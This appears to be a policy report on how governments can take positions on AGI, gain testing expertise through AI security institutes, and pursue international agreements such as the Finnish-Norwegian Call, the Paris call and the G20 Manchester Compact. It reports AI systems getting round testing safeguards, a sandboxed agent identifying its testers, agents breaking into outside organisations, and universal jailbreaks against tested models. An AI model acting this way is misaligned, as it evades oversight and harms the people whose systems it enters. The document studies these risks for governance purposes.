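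Putnam's main example is the 1978 summit in Bonn. Germany agreed to spend an extra 1% of national output, Japan to aim for faster growth, and President Carter to lift controls on US oil prices, which Congress had long resisted. The others worried about whether Carter could do it, but Germany and Japan still carried out their parts more than six months before he acted. In April 1979 he began lifting the controls by administrative decision. Putnam suggests that the negotiators trusted a promise if it was "clear and within his power". It also mattered that a faction inside each government had wanted the policy all along.

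A position on AGI can pass the same test if the government promises things it controls, such as its own licences, public contracts and votes at the UN. No country can pass it by promising to secure a global pause, because no government controls that outcome.

### The case for staying vague

Governments have decent reasons not to write any of this down, the most respectable being room to negotiate. Snyder and Borghard point out that an ambiguous threat lets a leader learn how the other side reacts before committing to anything, while a rigid one can lead to an unnecessary war. A government that announces its exact pause conditions may find that its partners would have accepted stricter ones, or that it can't accept a slightly different deal without embarrassment.

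A government can publish its aims and keep its negotiating mandate secret. Visible limits on what it can accept can even help. During the Panama Canal negotiations, the US secretary of state repeatedly warned the Panamanians that 67 senators would have to accept the treaty. Putnam uses the warning to show that a small win-set, meaning a narrow range of agreements that could win approval at home, can be a bargaining advantage. But the talks can fail if the other side's win-set is also small. So a national position should probably be firm about what the government wants to prevent and flexible about the means.

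A government may also fear losing investment, because AI companies choose where to put data centres and offices. AIGS warned in 2023 that domestic regulation without global coordination would push AI development to other jurisdictions. The companies' own public statements now give governments somewhat less reason for this fear. On the day Amodei asked Congress for a power to halt dangerous models, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people", The Business Times reported. It would seem inconsistent for these companies to punish a country for agreeing with them. But companies that ask Congress for a law may well still prefer a more permissive country when they choose where to build a data centre. A government can reduce this risk by limiting its position to frontier training and leaving ordinary use of AI alone. If the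 country hosts no frontier training, this should leave most of its potential investment unaffected.

The last reason is that nobody knows how the technology will develop. This is a good argument against putting a number into law, since a threshold for computing power could be out of date within a year, but not against stating conditions, which exist to deal with uncertainty. Some measures also make sense in almost any future. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026) reports on a forum in the US Capitol that discussed such "no-regrets" actions, and *Radical Optionality* recommends reporting requirements and whistleblower protection as ways to build regulators' capacity without large barriers to innovation. Tessari L'Allié wrote in *AIGS Canada’s statement on FLI’s Pause Giant AI Experiments Open Letter* (2023) that "good governance requires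 time to set up," and a government that waits until it is sure may no longer have that time.

### A model position for a country with no frontier developer

The country in this example has 20 million people, good universities, a few data centres and no company near the frontier. The numbers are illustrative.

1. By AGI we mean AI that can match or outperform people at most intellectual work. This position covers the training of models that approach AGI, and their use inside the companies that build them. It does not cover the AI tools that our hospitals, schools and businesses use today.
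2. AGI could arrive within three years or take more than twenty. We are preparing for three. We accept that its developers could lose control of it, and that the harm could reach us wherever they are.
3. We oppose building AGI until assessors independent of the developer find that people can reliably correct it and shut it down, and until countries without a developer have had a say in how much risk is acceptable. We do not seek a permanent ban.
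4. Nobody may train a frontier model here without a licence. Data centres must report large training runs. Within nine months, a randomly chosen citizens' assembly will advise parliament on what risks and benefits would justify AGI. Until parliament has replied, we will issue no licences.
5. We ask states that host frontier developers to license them too, to tell other governments promptly about serious incidents, and to negotiate limits that each side can verify. We will join an agreement among some of these states without waiting for all of them.
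6. We will call publicly for a joint pause in frontier training if any finding listed in our annex occurs. We will then vote for a pause in every international body to which we belong. We will support lifting it once developers meet the conditions in paragraph 3.
7. A parliamentary committee with its own scientific advisers will review this position every six months, and within 30 days of any finding in the annex. If the government does not act on such a finding, it must explain why to parliament.

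The government has the power to keep nearly every promise here. The country gives up almost nothing by freezing licensing, so others will believe the promise but may not care about it. The Network for Strategic Analysis argues, about Canada, that a country that won't build AGI has strong reasons to shape the rules while it still can. Whether others listen depends on what else the country can offer, such as chips, expertise or allies. The annex would need to list specific findings, such as a report from two national AI security institutes that a developer had lost control of a frontier model.

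### What changes if the country hosts a frontier developer

The licensing freeze in paragraph 4 now stops a real company, which employs voters, pays taxes and can threaten to leave. In Putnam's terms, the company takes part in the domestic negotiation, and foreign governments will wonder whether the prime minister can overrule it. She would do well to get the licensing law through parliament before she offers other governments a pause.

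Paragraph 6 must also state whether the government would pause its own developer alone. A workable version might read, "We will stop frontier training here for up to six weeks on our own authority, and for longer if the other host states stop too." Six weeks gives assessors time to investigate and other governments time to respond, without giving up a lead of several months. The government would also need to explain what happens in week seven if no other host state has stopped. If the developer has lost control of a model, a competitor's continued training would be a bad reason to restart, and the position should let the assessors extend the stop.

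The people who judge the risk also need more independence, because the government now profits from the company's success. A host state could adapt the suggestions that *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) makes for a single national project. A board of technical experts would have legal authority to block the training of new models. A risk-monitoring team, separate from the people who manage the risks, would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint. Another body would track foreign projects and plan for emergencies, including the discovery of an unacceptable risk. If the developer is private, the board would have to sit outside the company, and the board's members should not report to the ministry responsible for attracting AI investment.

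## How do governments gain the expertise to take a position?

A government that promises to act on certain findings needs people who can judge whether those findings are true. Most people with that expertise work for AI developers. Several governments have therefore set up AI security or safety institutes, which test advanced models and advise ministers. Britain's AISI, established in November 2023, is the best documented case of an institute influencing a national position.

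### What ministers need to judge

Ministers need to know what current models can do, how fast they are improving, whether their safeguards work and what rivals are doing. Developers control much of the evidence on the first three.

An institute can test released models without anyone's permission. In an experiment that the AI Security Institute (AISI) described in April 2026, its staff put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, to see what it could learn about its surroundings. Despite their precautions, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who its human operator was and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research. This matters to governments that rely on tests because a model that can tell who is testing it may behave better than usual.

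Testing an unreleased model requires the developer's cooperation. Companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before release, and may never release some of them, so a government that tests only public products will have outdated information about AI capabilities.

An institute can measure the speed of progress by giving successive models the same tests. Quinn reported that AISI used this method to find that cyber capabilities were doubling every four months, which would mean an eightfold increase in a year. But these tests don't show how fast research is moving inside a company. METR could estimate the speed-up in Anthropic's research only because the company invited it to review internal data and interview staff, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

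AISI's testers needed minutes to find a general-purpose, or "universal", jailbreak in one generation of models and several hours in the next. According to DIGIT, they could still get past the safeguards of every system they tested. These results concern misuse by customers. To judge whether a company could contain a model that tried to escape from its own servers, an institute would need the company's logs, security arrangements and incident reports.

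Developers can't tell a government much about foreign competitors. Amodei says US companies' models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, but he can't see inside Chinese laboratories and he has an interest in the answer. A government can test the models that Chinese companies publish, but for anything else it has to rely on its intelligence services and those of its allies.

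### Warning signs and "no-regrets" actions

Being able to test models doesn't tell a government which results should worry it. On 18 September 2025 the Federation of American Scientists brought about 80 people from government, industry and research to the US Capitol to discuss this, and it published its account in January 2026. Participants thought that academic benchmarks were a poor guide to danger. The federation suggested watching for AI systems that can:

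- automate significant portions of research and development;
- operate autonomously over long periods;
- contribute meaningfully to military or strategic decisions.

Participants also wanted governments to monitor for increased bioweapons activity, since it could be an early sign that AI was helping untrained people make such weapons.

Participants in the forum disagreed about when AGI would arrive, and some warned against basing policy on any single estimate, so the forum concentrated on "no-regrets" actions that would be worth taking on almost any timeline. Government agencies could test models themselves, write plans for a loss of control and rehearse them in wargames. A coordination hub, modelled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center, could combine intelligence and planning from different agencies without directing AI development. Participants were sceptical of a "Manhattan Project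 for AI" because private companies do most of the work and much of it is open.

The federation also proposed secure channels through which companies could report incidents without fear of "unclear or punitive responses". A government might regret adopting this proposal, because if a company reports that it has lost control of a model, officials may need to stop its training, which the company could see as punishment. A sensible compromise would be to promise no fines for prompt reports but keep the power to halt training.

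The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, funded and helped organize the event. The event also followed the Chatham House Rule, which forbids attributing remarks to speakers, so readers can't tell how many participants held each view. Still, the options are fairly modest, and someone who opposes any pause could support nearly all of them.

### From AISI's tests to a cabinet committee

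In an earlier case, a test led to a fairly small change in policy. In spring 2026, AISI evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and found a significant improvement on simulated multi-step cyberattacks. Ministers then cited AISI's work in an open letter urging British firms to follow official security guidance. The Record reported that some researchers, including the security technologist Bruce Schneier, thought early claims about Mythos risked overstating the immediate threat. The letter was probably reasonable, because better basic security is useful even if those claims were overstated.

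In November the advice went to the prime minister and concerned loss of control. AISI's directors set it out in a four-page letter dated 29 November (de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They drew on three years of the institute's research, as well as data from OpenAI, Anthropic and independent organizations. Inc. Russia (2026) gives a detailed account of their evidence:

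- In August, Claude did most of the work in 26% of Anthropic's research tasks under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. AI contributed substantially to more than 90% of the research.
- The average OpenAI researcher directed agents that did the equivalent of almost six eight-hour days of work every day, up from about half a day at the start of the year.
- At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the agents' work in September would have cost about twice what the company paid its researchers, excluding shares.
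- Anthropic had not yet recorded any fully autonomous process for developing new models.

These figures suggest that automated research, the first of the federation's warning signs, had at least partly appeared. But they mostly measure how much work AI does, and are weak evidence of how much that work speeds up progress. A researcher who directs six days of agent work each day may spend much of her own day checking it for errors.

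The directors thought that automation could speed up progress considerably as early as 2027. They also worried about partial automation. If AI systems write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to use other AI systems to check the work, and any errors those systems miss could affect the next generation of models. People disagree about when, or whether, recursive self-improvement in the strict sense will happen, but this concern doesn't depend on it.

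The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes their main conclusion that AI could outpace human control on the current course, which they introduced with "we believe, though remain highly uncertain". They also wrote that current safety techniques "have significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows those techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems. This second finding is more solid than the forecast because it is about a lack of evidence.

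According to Inc. Russia, they said progress might be slower if computing power or training data ran short, or if AI systems remained unable to interpret ambiguous results on their own. They also acknowledged that many of their figures came from the developers' internal assessments.

Burnham read the main conclusion to the Liaison Committee on 30 November, including the words "highly uncertain", and his office published the directors' letter that afternoon. But his office's press release quotes him on a "tipping point" without that qualification. Other governments that read only the press release would think AISI was more confident than it is.

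Burnham announced the AI Cabinet Committee the same day. When a member of parliament asked in February how departments coordinated their preparations for a loss of control, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, answered for the technology department in March and pointed to AISI's research. Research can inform a decision, but a cabinet committee can make one that binds the whole government. The letter probably didn't cause Burnham to create the committee, since he had already been talking to AISI and company leaders for several days, but it let parliament and the public see the advice behind his decision.

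AISI published more evidence a day later. It had spent five months building its hardest cyberattack test, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. Two OpenAI models solved it, and GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over five hours, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The simulated network had no human defenders, and the models ran without their usual safeguards, so a real attack would probably be harder. AISI nevertheless called the result "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models did original security research that it had not seen before and can probably do more than it measured. The models solved the test the first time AISI used it, so AISI will need harder tests to measure how much better the next model is.

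### How four institutes compare

The AI Security Institute describes itself as the world's largest government team working on AI safety and security research, so the other three presumably have fewer staff. The Canadian and Singaporean institutes were set up in 2024.

| Institute | Budget | Legal power over developers | Access to frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain: AI Security Institute | About $80 million a year, if Associated Press's ratio is right | None; developers cooperate voluntarily | Often before release, but not always |
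| United States: Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence | About $10 million a year | Unclear, because the government's framework for evaluating models is secret | US officials want to review American models before foreign partners do |
| Canada: Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million over five years | None at its launch | By agreement with developers |
| Singapore: Singapore AI Safety Institute | Public money, through a university research centre | None at its launch | By agreement with developers |

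The Associated Press reported that the US centre gets about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of AISI's budget, which would give AISI about $80 million. The Prime Minister's Office lists £200 million from the last Spending Review and another £500 million from the Budget, but these figures don't confirm the ratio because the money also pays for cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The ratio is plausible, since AISI would get around £65 million a year, or about $85 million at $1.30 to the pound, if the £200 million covers three years and nearly all of it goes to the institute.

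The ratio is also a weaker measure of national expertise than it seems. The US can draw on its intelligence agencies and other parts of government, and the Office of the National Cyber Director reportedly wanted new models reviewed in September. Access depends more on where the developers are than on an institute's budget. The US government can pressure American companies in ways that Britain can't, as it did in June with the Commerce Department's order to Anthropic.

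Little is public about how the United States uses its access to frontier models. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House announced a framework for evaluating these models in August but did not release it. When a model passes an American review, an ally therefore can't tell how demanding the review was.

Singapore's institute helps develop evaluation tools and common practices, according to CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards*. This is a sensible specialization for a small country, since other institutes can use a good tool even if Singapore never gets access to an unreleased model.

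### Can an institute judge companies it depends on?

Critics of voluntary testing can point to September 2026. According to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026), Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the first time it had bypassed the institute. Then, on 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The White House had reportedly asked both companies to keep the new models from AISI until US authorities had tested them (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI*). A senior US official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model, though the companies didn't respond to Kelly's request for confirmation.

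*Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) describes British fears that only the US government would get to review frontier models. If the report is right, AISI depends on Washington as well as on the companies. Even a company that wanted to cooperate with AISI might have to wait, and AISI might see a model only after its public release.

Depending on companies for models to test could also make an institute reluctant to criticize them, because a developer that dislikes one report can refuse to submit its next model. AISI's published work shows little sign of this so far. It has reported that every system it tested was vulnerable, told the prime minister that safety techniques may be inadequate and publicized how well OpenAI's models attack a network. But even a frank report can still rely on data the companies selected. AISI's letter relied heavily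 on figures from OpenAI and Anthropic, and developers who wanted to look either safe or impressive would have some freedom in how they calculated such figures.

People also move between government and industry. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, chairs a government research agency. A House of Commons committee expressed concern that he had taken a global lobbying role, according to a letter on the UK Parliament website. An institute needs staff who understand how developers work, so hiring nobody with industry experience would be worse. Cooling-off periods and published declarations of interest would reduce conflicts of interest with few drawbacks.

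A legal right of access is the more fundamental remedy. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, and its allies told US Senate leaders that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to", and asked for mandatory, independent audits (ARI 2026). In his November essay, Amodei also asked for mandatory testing by government agencies or organizations they license. Britain could require developers to submit models before selling them there, but a company might then launch late in Britain or not at all. Britain would have even less influence over models that a US company uses only internally.

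AISI next plans to publish draft voluntary industry standards on monitoring frontier models, transparency about automated research, and risk management. Developers currently set their own limits on acceptable risk, and outsiders often can't check whether they keep to them. The standards would help with the first problem, but they would help with the second only if companies gave outsiders the access needed to check.

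### What if ministers ignore the advice?

Ministers can ignore their experts, sometimes for months. In January 2026 a member of the House of Lords quoted AISI's warning that the worst case could be "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control". According to Westminster Brief, the government replied that existing regulators would continue to regulate AI, informed by AISI's findings. Ten months later a different prime minister made the same risk central to his G20 plans. AISI had better evidence by then, but Britain had also suffered a cyberattack on a government department, and OpenAI's agents had broken into outside companies. It is hard to say how much of this change was due to the expert advice.

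Institutes are still useful because a minister who becomes worried about AI after an incident needs competent advice within days, and building a team that can test frontier models takes years. Ministers may also have good reasons to reject advice, since scientists have no special authority on how much risk is acceptable. According to DIGIT, AISI did not intend its first public trends report to make policy recommendations.

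Ministers should still have to explain themselves. A government could publish its institute's main warnings, redacting details that would help attackers, and reply to each within 30 days. Parliament could then question both ministers and the institute, if the institute agreed to attend. According to another letter, published on the UK Parliament website in September, AISI left a committee's July meeting request unconfirmed for almost two months, then proposed a date when members would be away.

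### What can a state without an institute use?

Most states have no AI institute of their own, but their officials can read what others publish. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) covers two years of the institute's model tests and is free to read. The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is broader in scope and reviews published research on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI and on ways to reduce those risks. Governments with their own institute use it too. In a 2025 letter about AISI, Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, cited the report when he told parliament that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them.

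The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly decided to create in August 2025, has 40 members who serve in a personal capacity. It assesses existing research and does not prescribe policy. It published a brief in September 2026. The panel's main advantage is probably legitimacy, because a government that distrusts British or American experts may accept the same conclusion from a group whose members come from every region.

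Published reports cannot replace tests of new models. A review of published research can cover an unreleased model only if a developer or institute has written about it, and a yearly report is slow when cyber capabilities double every four months. A state could reasonably use such reports to form a general position on AGI, but it would need faster information to decide whether an incident from the previous week calls for action.

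Britain's offer could help governments gain this expertise. Burnham said on 30 November that he was opening up AISI's "capabilities and expertise" to other countries. The offer fits a September request by more than 20 national leaders that countries in every region have access to scientific capacity and trusted evaluation. The announcement doesn't specify which countries qualify, what they would receive or who pays. A briefing on published results would add little, while early access to test results would be valuable but might require the developers' consent.

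A state that accepts the offer would depend on Britain, which depends on American companies and apparently on the US government's permission. The state could reduce this dependence by employing perhaps five to ten specialists of its own. They couldn't evaluate every frontier model, but they could repeat some tests on released models, ask AISI how it reached its conclusions and tell their ministers when the answer was unconvincing.

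## How do national positions lead to international consultation?

Consultation usually starts when one or two governments draft a short text and ask others to sign it. The text often includes a call for a forum where officials can meet with authority to bargain. The forum's members then negotiate commitments they would have to keep. Many efforts stop after the signatures, because signing requires very little of a government, while negotiating requires it to offer concessions.

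By early December 2026, none of the main international efforts on frontier AI had led to negotiations over limits on development. Finland and Norway had drafted a text, collected signatures and asked for a new institution at the UN. France had gathered promises from a smaller group of governments and ten companies. Britain planned to use an existing forum, the G20. The United States and China had agreed to hold talks, but had not agreed on what the talks should produce.

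### The September Call

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched their text on 21 September, as leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly. President of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) is shorter than most press releases. It states that AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control, and points to recent cases in which AI systems got round testing safeguards and broke into real computer systems. The leaders then made three requests:

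1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organizations should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents and give countries in every region access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution". It would set standards, enable verification (checking that others keep an agreement) and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds.

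Asking companies for mandatory testing is a little odd, since no company can impose it on its rivals. The Jakarta Post reported that the leaders had urged binding safety measures, but the text includes no request for a law. The testing would also happen before deployment, so a company could train a dangerous model and use it internally for months without breaking the protocol.

The wording on access for every region probably helped to attract signatures from Kenya, South Africa and Kazakhstan. The leaders also wrote that stronger oversight must not widen the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits. Poorer countries reasonably worry about this, because rules written by rich countries could easily keep useful models from them.

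### What would it mean to convene states?

The proposed institution that would summon governments to a meeting is the most ambitious part of the Call and the most relevant to a pause. The Call provides for the meeting but leaves the other steps open. Governments would have to agree on the thresholds in advance, and evaluators would have to test models against them, including models that companies haven't released. Someone would need the authority to declare that a model had crossed a threshold. Once summoned, the governments would have to decide what to do.

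Suppose the threshold is a model that can design its own successor without human help, and a Californian company reports that it has one. The institution could bring ministers together within days. If they had never agreed on a response, they would probably spend the meeting arguing about whether the report was accurate and whether any response was justified, while the company kept training. They would only need to check the evidence if they had already agreed that such a finding leads to a six-week halt.

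A meeting without an agreed response would still have some value. Every government would get the same information at roughly the same time, and the company's home government would have to explain itself. A state that wanted a pause could propose one there, instead of contacting other governments one at a time as it would have to now.

However, a government could satisfy the request to "explore" merely by commissioning a study. Brakel (2026), responding for the Future of Life Institute in *We must pressure AI companies*, said the leaders had called for the creation of an international governance institution, which overstates what they wrote.

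### What the Call omits

The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* noted that the leaders' text does not outright suggest a slowdown. The closest the text comes is a sentence reporting that leading scientists and executives fear development could outpace people's ability to manage the risks. A government could respond to that fear by slowing development or by managing it better, and all three of the leaders' requests are for better management.

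The Call also sets no limit on training, no deadline and no penalty. It doesn't define frontier AI or mention recursive self-improvement. The leaders welcomed "recently launched initiatives" without naming any. The Straits Times lists several from the previous week, including Microsoft's draft code of conduct for building advanced models and safety proposals that OpenAI published on the day of the launch. Amodei's essay on pacing was nine days old, so the leaders could have endorsed it by name.

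The leaders could have made a stronger request. According to Brakel, the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, had urged countries a week before the launch to press companies to limit the use of recursive self-improvement immediately, until research had made it safe. The leaders may have left this out because they disagreed with it, or because including it would have lost them signatures. The second reason seems more likely to me than it would for a longer text, since every sentence in a one-page statement has to suit every signatory.

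### Who signed and who did not

Twenty-two people from 20 countries and the European Commission had signed the statement at its launch. Press counts differ because Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and because the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, represents no single country. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) gives 22 countries, while The Straits Times counted 20 countries and the European Union. The statement stayed open to other leaders, so the total may have risen since September.

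The signatories include the leaders of Germany, Spain, the Netherlands, Canada, Australia and Singapore. The foreign ministers of Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates signed for their countries. Von der Leyen's signature does not commit the EU's member states, and several large ones, including France, Italy and Poland, did not sign.

The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India also did not sign. No permanent member of the UN Security Council signed, and only five of the G20's 19 member countries did: Australia, Canada, Germany, South Africa and Türkiye. The signatories were therefore mostly asking other countries' companies to change their behavior. Britain and France should probably not count as opponents, since each started its own effort within weeks, and governments often prefer a text they can take the lead on.

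### The UN debates

The day after the launch, Secretary-General António Guterres used his farewell address to call for the "responsible pacing" of AI, according to Aguirre. This went further than the Call, which Guterres had welcomed. Stubb and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, pressed for stronger controls in the same debate, and Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

On 23 September the Security Council heard from Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had attacked in July. They asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. These requests overlap heavily with the Call, but the executives and the 22 signatories agreed mainly on measures that do not affect the speed of development.

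In response to such requests, the General Assembly can create a new body by majority vote, and no country has a veto, but it cannot order a state to admit inspectors. The Security Council can issue binding orders, but any of its five permanent members can block them. Even if the United States objected, the Call's supporters could therefore set up an institution that publishes standards and convenes meetings, but it would need American consent to inspect American data centres.

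Aguirre thought governments should act without waiting for any of this. He asked every country to license AI systems before development and again before release, to halt recursive self-improvement, and to exclude from its market any company that fails basic safety requirements. A signatory could exclude companies under its own laws, though its citizens would lose access to those companies' models.

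### The Paris call

Macron brought together about 50 participants in Paris and by video on 9 November. The meeting followed talks between leaders and AI executives at the G7 summit in Évian in June, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). Under France's presidency, the G7 had also planned to discuss making countries' methods of assessing AI risk easier to compare.

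The meeting ended with a declaration, which the Prime Minister of Canada published as *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). It cites the September Call as part of the groundwork. The table compares the two. Some of the Paris commitments listed there come from ABC Color's account of the announcement by the Élysée, the French president's office.

| Subject | September Call | Paris call |
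|---|---|---|
| Governments | Leaders from 20 countries, plus the Commission's president | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway |
| Companies | None | Ten, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI |
| Type of text | Requests, mostly to others | Commitments by the signatories |
| Testing | Companies test before deployment and give independent evaluators access | Signatories build a common framework for evaluation; safety standards apply throughout a model's life |
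| Publishing results | General support for transparency | Signatories put non-sensitive results in a shared public repository |
| Incidents | Governments share reports of serious incidents | Signatories strengthen early warnings, including of loss of control; governments open confidential channels for whistleblowers |
| Stopping a model | Nothing specific | Developers build ways to interrupt a model's operation |
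| Liability | Nothing | Governments clarify who is responsible for large-scale harm, including across borders |
| International body | Explore an institution that could convene states at capability thresholds | Study a mechanism for international cooperation |
| Slowing development | Nothing | Nothing among the commitments that the Élysée announced |

The Paris call's main advantage is that two leading developers signed it. In September, governments asked companies to accept independent evaluation, and seven weeks later OpenAI and Anthropic promised to make such evaluation easier. The commitment to follow safety standards "across the model lifecycle" is also broader than a commitment to test before deployment, because it could cover training and internal use.

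That commitment applies to standards that "competent national authorities" have established or recognized. An American company would presumably look to American authorities. If those authorities recognize only weak standards, the company can keep its promise without changing much. But a strict standard could require a company to stop training until it had passed a test, so the wording allows for a pause if the relevant government wants one.

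The developers have promised to build ways of interrupting a model, which means switching off a system that is already running. A company could do this and still start training a more capable system the next day. Interruption would help in an incident like the attack on Hugging Face, but it would not give governments more time to prepare for AGI.

The commitments that ABC Color lists do not include convening states when AI reaches capability thresholds. Governments would study a mechanism for cooperation, which might or might not include the power to convene states in this way. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) adds that the Élysée's communiqué gave no timetable for implementation and no sanctions. Without sanctions, a company that breaks its promise would mainly risk embarrassment.

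The November list also has fewer governments. Five of its six had signed the September text, but 15 other countries that signed in September are not on it. Japan, Britain, Sierra Leone and the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting but are not listed as signatories. The British government's account, *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026), reports that Burnham offered AISI's expertise and promised to advance international standards, but does not mention signing. According to Libnanews, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported more exchange on risk assessment but stressed that states could monitor models in different ways. The published list of companies did not include Google, Meta, xAI or any Chinese developer, though it was still open.

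Macron's own account was more generous. According to the translation in NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026), he posted that he had obtained commitments "from everyone" on independent assessment, sharing alerts and holding developers accountable. Other participants may have given him assurances in the meeting, but governments should check who signed before relying on those commitments.

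### The Manchester Compact

Burnham began his effort at the UN on 22 September by presenting Britain as an "honest broker" that could use its G20 presidency to secure a global agreement (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, citing Politico). On 30 November he named the proposed agreement the Manchester Compact and set out the four guardrails that Britain wants in it.

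The G20 has a large advantage over the group that signed in September because the United States, China, India, Japan and France all belong to it. That membership is also a disadvantage, because G20 leaders adopt declarations by consensus, and a president who opposes "globalist regulation" could insist on removing any sentence he disliked. The declaration would not be legally binding even if he accepted all of it.

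In his UN speech, Burnham compared the plan with the response to the 2008 financial crisis. The G20 formed small working groups that agreed on principles for each country to implement, according to ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026). He said this method had worked, and he promised global principles and standards on transparency and access.

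The G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis is a useful model for how to organize consultation on AGI, but it makes success look more likely than it is. In 2008 banks were failing in the most powerful member countries, so their governments badly wanted new rules, and they had financial regulators who could implement them. Most G20 members have no regulator with comparable power over frontier AI developers, and the US government does not currently want to slow its own developers. Small working groups would still help, because officials from five countries can draft a definition of a serious incident much faster than officials from 20.

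### Is November 2027 too late?

The leaders will meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to the Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026). This may be too late. AISI's directors had just told Burnham that automated research could speed up progress considerably as early as 2027. If they are right, developers might begin to lose control of AI some months before the leaders agree to keep it under control.

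In Britain's defence, a year is a short time in diplomacy. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines took 14 months from the first invitation to the signing ceremony, which was exceptionally fast. The summit is also a deadline, so officials can agree on parts of the work before then. A rushed text would probably be vaguer, and the guardrails are already vague.

The complaint seems right about any measure meant to prevent recursive self-improvement, but weaker about incident reporting and independent evaluation, which would be useful at almost any date. Burnham could answer most of it by splitting the work. G20 ministers could agree on incident reporting by the summer of 2027, and Britain could announce in advance what it would ask other governments to do if AISI found a sharp acceleration before the summit. Without such a plan, a government that became alarmed in May would have to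 wait for the meeting in November.

### The US-China dialogue

The United States and China agreed on their AI talks at a summit in Washington in late September. The two governments published almost identical descriptions, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side. Both said the dialogue was for exchanging views on risks and benefits, the next exchange would be by or in November, and the two countries would set up a communication channel for incidents.

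The White House used the name "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said that both sides had agreed to the term, while the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. The difference is harmless as long as both governments mean the same technology, but it would matter more if one later proposed a limit on superintelligence in the strict sense and the other thought the limit covered all chatbots.

The channel is meant for accidents as well as attacks. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* cites Christopher LaRoche, who wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government could assure the other that it wasn't carrying out a deliberate attack. OpenAI's agents had already broken into an Australian government data portal. If they had broken into a Chinese power company, American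 officials would have wanted to tell Beijing within hours that nobody had ordered it.

A telephone line alone would not be enough, because Chinese officials would also need a reason to believe the explanation, such as the company's logs, and the Americans would have to be willing to hand those over. The governments would also have to agree on what counts as an incident. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) found it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would have to tell the other. The investor Stephen Wu asked who would sit at each end of the line, which matters because a diplomat with no access to AI developers would have little to report.

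Trump limited the dialogue's scope almost as soon as he agreed to it. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, he told reporters that the United States is "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he was "not looking to open it up" because his country was leading by at least a year. Reporting accidents would be consistent with both statements, but testing models jointly with China would be harder to reconcile with them.

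Expectations for the next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, were modest. Bessent had said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought Trump's confidence in the American lead made him more willing to talk, but that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

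Trump and Xi met for about an hour, three days after the US Commerce Department moved to tighten China's access to advanced chips. The main result on AI was the spoken understanding about military decisions, which Bessent described as an agreement that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He counted it among the trip's main achievements and said it would not affect competition over AI.

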